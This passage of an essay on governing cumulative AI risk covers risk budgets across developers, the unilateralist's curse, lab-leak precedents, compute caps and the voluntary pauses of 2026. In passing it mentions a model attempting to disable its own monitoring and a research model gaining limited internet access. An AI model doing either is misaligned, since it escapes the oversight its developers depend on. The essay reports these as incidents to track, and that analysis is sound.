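Koessler and colleagues argue that risk estimates shouldn't decide anything by themselves yet, because they are very unreliable and a strict limit would encourage companies to produce low ones. This is a serious problem for a budget, because a bias shared by all the estimates carries into the total. If every estimate is ten times too low, developers who appear to stay within a total of 1% could be running a risk of nearly 10%. SaferAI replies that a company that sets a capability threshold has already chosen an acceptable level of risk, even if it doesn't realise it. That is a good reason to write the number down so that other people can challenge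 it, but the number may still be inaccurate. As a compromise, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggests using numbers where possible and systematic descriptions of the risk elsewhere.

AI companies have barely started to set such a budget. At the end of 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that none of them stated both the probability and the severity of the risk they would accept. Nearly all scored below 10% for defining an acceptable level of risk, and Meta scored highest, at 22%.

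*CENTRY* goes further than most proposals in describing how to keep a budget up to date. It would monitor an AI system's inputs and actions, keep re-estimating the risk from its data, hardware and model, and restrict any of the three that exceeded its share of the budget. Its guarantees depend on accurate estimates and effective restrictions. It also covers only one deployed system, so 200 systems could each stay within budget while the total risk kept growing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* still lists the build-up of risk across the industry as something researchers don't know how to measure properly.

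One website, Delegation Risk Framework, applies the term "risk budgeting" to AI safety in general. Ozzie Gooen wrote it in a few days with substantial help from the AI model Claude, and its *About This Site* page warns that the ideas are untested and some details may be invented. Its *Quantified Risk Budgeting* page suggests borrowing a rule from finance that attributes risk to each part according to how much the total would rise if that part grew slightly. The page also calls verification the weakest link, which fits what is known about testing for rare failures.

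A regulator could avoid some of these estimates by limiting something it can count. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes a cap on the total computing power for high-stakes training runs, with permits that developers can trade. The permits required for a run would equal its computing power times a multiplier, which would be higher for developers with weaker safeguards. With a multiplier of 2, a run that used 10 units of computing power would require permits for 20.

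This cap would cover all developers at once, but Christoph admits that "compute is not harm". If better algorithms doubled what developers could get from the same computing power every year, a constant cap would allow training runs about 1,000 times as effective after ten years. The regulator would have to keep lowering the cap or raising the multipliers, and it would again need an estimate of the risk to decide by how much.

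## Who could hold many AI developers to one total?

A ten-year budget for AI risk needs a regulator that can refuse any of the 200 releases, and no such regulator exists. If each of the five developers instead set its own limit of 1% over the decade, and all five stayed within it, the total risk could still reach 4.9%, assuming their risks are independent.

A developer that wanted to hold the total at 1% would need to know how much risk the others were taking, but it can see only its own systems. Its restraint might also make little difference. If four developers each run a 0.1% risk and a fifth runs 5%, the total is about 5.4%. If the four careful developers shut down, the total falls only to 5%, whereas if the fifth halves its risk, the total falls to about 2.9%.

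Each developer would also bear only part of the harm. Suppose a $1 billion safeguard lowers the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $10 billion to the world. A company worth $500 billion can't lose more than $500 billion, so the safeguard is worth at most $500 million to the company's owners, even if courts would hold it liable for all the damage. This is one reason to doubt that lawsuits are enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and agrees with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who argues for keeping liability and adding regulation.

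In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies said in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole field.

### One optimist is enough

Separate decisions can also go wrong without competition. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that a group can take too many risks even if every member cares only about the common good. If any one member can act alone, the decision depends on whoever is most optimistic.

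Suppose that publishing a certain model's weights would do more harm than good, with a value of −1 on some scale. Several developers could each publish an equivalent model, and each estimates the value with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. Each then has about a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would be beneficial. The chance that at least one of N developers makes this mistake is

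1 − (1 − 0.16)^N

This is the same formula as for repeated risks, with mistaken judgements in place of catastrophes. It gives about a 50% chance of at least one mistaken judgement among four developers, 58% among five and 82% among ten.

One remedy is for each developer to require a higher estimate before acting when others could act too. If the values of possible projects are spread evenly around zero, also with a standard deviation of 1, the best rule for four developers is to act only on an estimate above 1. This cuts the chance of the mistake from 50% to about 9%. Voting lowers it further. If five developers go ahead only when at least three are in favour, the chance falls from 58% to about 3%.

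The vote helps only if the developers make different mistakes. If they all rely on the same misleading evidence, they will make the same mistake. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act can exclude people who thought the project was a bad idea and so never acquired the ability. A vote among AI developers would leave out everyone who refused to build advanced AI, as well as the billions of other people whom a catastrophe would affect.

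The main objection is that the historical record may favour people who act against most others' judgement. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede this point about the record. They reply that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, and that successes may be easier to remember than failures. The record is also a poor guide to catastrophes that nobody would survive, since it can't contain any.

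*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people are wrong to treat the unilateralist's curse as affecting all agents. Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational agents could avoid it without communicating. But that requires each developer to hold back even when its own estimate is favourable, and a company that expects its rivals to go ahead has little reason to hold back.

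Scientists have sometimes paused research together. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium lasted until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines. But a single refusal can block an agreement that needs everyone.

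### Forty-two laboratories

Biologists have already argued over the total risk from many separate institutions. In *The unacceptable risks of a man-made pandemic* (2012), Lynn Klotz and Edward Sylvester counted 42 institutions working with live SARS or potentially pandemic flu viruses, and assumed that each had a 0.3% chance per year of letting one escape. A laboratory director might find that tolerable, but the chance of at least one escape among all 42 is about 12% in a single year, and the cumulative chance reaches 80% in less than 13 years.

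But an escape may not start a pandemic, and the 0.3% was a rough assumption. In 2014, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby made a narrower estimate, for experiments that create dangerous, easily spread flu viruses. They started from recorded infections among laboratory staff, about one for every 500 laboratory-years, and gave each infection a 5% to 60% chance of starting a pandemic. That works out to a risk of 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year. Ten such laboratories working for ten years would have a 1% to 9.5% chance of causing a pandemic.

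The virologist Ron Fouchier, who had made bird flu transmissible between ferrets, objected that his laboratory had much better protection than the average one behind these figures. He calculated the danger at less than once in 33 billion years, which is more than twice the age of the universe. He was right that an average can overstate the risk at an unusually careful laboratory, but a mistake in his calculation is far more likely than the event he was calculating. In 2014 a US government laboratory accidentally sent another laboratory a flu sample contaminated with deadly H5N1.

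The American government stopped funding certain experiments of this kind in October 2014 and lifted the pause in December 2017. Because many laboratories depended on its money, it could stop their experiments all at once without first settling what the total risk was. It could not stop laboratories with other funders this way. The leading AI developers have no common funder that could do the same.

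### What the existing rules limit

None of the main rules and agreements on advanced AI caps the total risk from all developers. Under the European Union's Code of Practice, each company that signs must assess and reduce the serious risks from its own models and decide whether those risks are acceptable. A company can comply without knowing what any other company is doing, and there is no limit on the number of companies.

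California's SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and report certain incidents. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Forty incidents that each injured 30 people would injure 1,200 in total, but none would meet that definition.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor could check whether a company follows its own rules, but no single auditor is responsible for adding up the risks from all six companies.

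The Paris Call of November 2026 covers more of the industry. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes stronger American legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. It would also let the government block a release or training run that posed an unacceptable risk. The government could then refuse the next applicant, but the law would cap the total risk only if it also required the government to count the risk from what it had already approved.

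### Seeing the same problem at five companies

Even without a cap, someone could watch for signs that the total is rising. Suppose one model in 20 has a near miss, such as an attempt to disable its own monitoring. A developer that releases four models a year will see one about every five years and may dismiss it as a fluke. Anyone with data from five such developers will see one about every year.

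*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines whether reporting rules would catch such patterns. It proposes eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and tests them on ten cases. The criteria worked well for single, severe events with a clear cause. Two other cases met the criteria only because small harms could be added up. In one, users of the chatbot Grok created sexualised images of people without their consent, at a rate of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might not have triggered a response, but the total harm was severe.

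SB 53 and the EU's AI Act assess incidents one at a time, but the EU's rules for banks require a bank to combine computer failures that have the same root cause. Gomez and colleagues conclude that spotting patterns in AI incidents across companies requires data from several developers. The developers hold most of this data but have the least incentive to report it. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, which the developer may never see.

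Pooled data would still miss some harms. One of the ten cases involved a group of Russian influence campaigns, which intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered without data from AI companies.

### Capping something easier to count

A regulator that can't measure the total risk could instead limit something that increases it, such as the number of large training runs. If every run carries the same unknown risk, going from 20 runs a year to five lowers the upper limit on the total risk by three quarters, however risky each run is. Developers might respond by making each run larger and more dangerous. The regulator would also have to decide who gets the five runs. An auction would favour the richest companies, and allocating runs by past releases would shut out new companies.

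Limiting the computing power for each training run avoids that choice, but it may miss dangerous models. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worried that this undermines international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing centres, because smaller, unmonitored ones could soon train dangerous models. A commenter replied that Anthropic's most capable models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

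In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. In their illustration, a company cuts this share from 64% to about 20% and moves the difference mainly to serving customers and safety work. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay by about a year the point at which AI rapidly accelerates its own development.

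Like a limit on each release, a limit on the share of computing used for research doesn't limit the total. A 15% cap would reduce that company's research computing by a factor of about 4.3, but the company could return to its original level once it had 4.3 times as many chips. A flat 15% cap would also favour established companies, which can use the other 85% of their chips to serve millions of people. A new company with few customers needs most of its chips for research. The rule would therefore need an exemption for small developers, which large ones might try to use through subsidiaries.

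Companies would also have reasons to under-report, and could do so by labelling capability research as safety work or running it on undeclared chips. In the longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) acknowledge that their basic audit isn't strong enough to withstand this, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any other limit on AI research needs similar audits, since a company could break the rules on unmonitored chips.

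OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limiting capability more directly, using *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would agree on a series of levels, and none would pass the next level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea but notes that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes later and teaches models skills such as writing code. A company could stay at the agreed level and still make its model much better at hacking.

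The pace of progress is hard to measure even from inside a company. When METR assessed how fast Anthropic was advancing, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what slowing the field would mean in practice, so supporters and opponents can argue with different policies in mind.

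### What the pauses of 2026 achieved

In the meantime, some companies have slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. If five developers posed equal risks every day, stopping one of them for 11 days would remove about 0.6% of a year's exposure. The pause could still have been worthwhile, because OpenAI tightened its containment before resuming.

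On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

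The AI Futures Project has estimated what such measures would achieve. Its median figures, from Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and from Larsen and Dean, are:

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait before research use | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
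| 60- to 90-day wait before research use | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 15% cap on computing for capability research | AI rapidly accelerating its own development | About a year |

The six weeks shrink to a few days because Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The figures for the waiting periods assume that companies apply the waits throughout the period of rapid progress.

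In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. None of Anthropic's voluntary steps comes close to that, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days absurdly inadequate. Combining measures may do more. According to *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a research cap would slow progress at once, while a waiting period has more lasting benefits.

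Companies can't easily organise a longer delay among themselves. Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support, and competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. There is also a good reason not to leave the matter to them, which is that a leading company can gain from a limit that stops others catching up, even if it proposes the limit sincerely. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company is winning the race whose speed he wants to help set.

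Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervision works because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who can only report a problem can't make a company stop.

### Countries that stay out

An American law could cover most of the leading developers but not all. Suppose it held American companies to a combined 1% risk over ten years while developers elsewhere ran a combined 3% risk. The total would be about 4%, and even a complete halt in the United States would leave it at 3%.

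It could be worse than that if foreign developers used the time to take the lead and were less careful. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a one-year delay could use up the whole lead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, answer that limits on American companies would also slow China, because Chinese companies learn from American models and could steal American companies' methods. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the more important American advantage is about nine times as much computing power, which a pause in research wouldn't remove. That advantage would matter less if developers could train frontier models with modest computing power.

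These replies support a delay of months more strongly than one of many years. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years and probably require an agreement with China. He would start by pausing AI research to show that the United States was serious, whereas Amodei rejects a pause because he fears authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. The American and Chinese governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Each side could use it to warn the other about a dangerous system, but a shared total would also require each to let the other verify how much risk it was taking.

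### The price of waiting

Delay does harm even if every country agrees to it. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. This harm is central to Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence, since a person who dies before a cure arrives gains nothing from a safer future.

About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of a world population of 8 billion. Suppose, very optimistically, that superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths as soon as it arrived. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay would then save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If the risk from AI is 10%, the extra year would have to remove about a thirteenth of it. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the delay would need to lower the risk by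 0.075 points.

On the same optimistic assumption, a measure that delays superintelligence by three days needs to lower the risk by only about 0.006 points to be worthwhile. Like Bostrom's calculation, this one leaves out future generations, and anyone who counts them would accept a much longer delay for the same reduction in risk.
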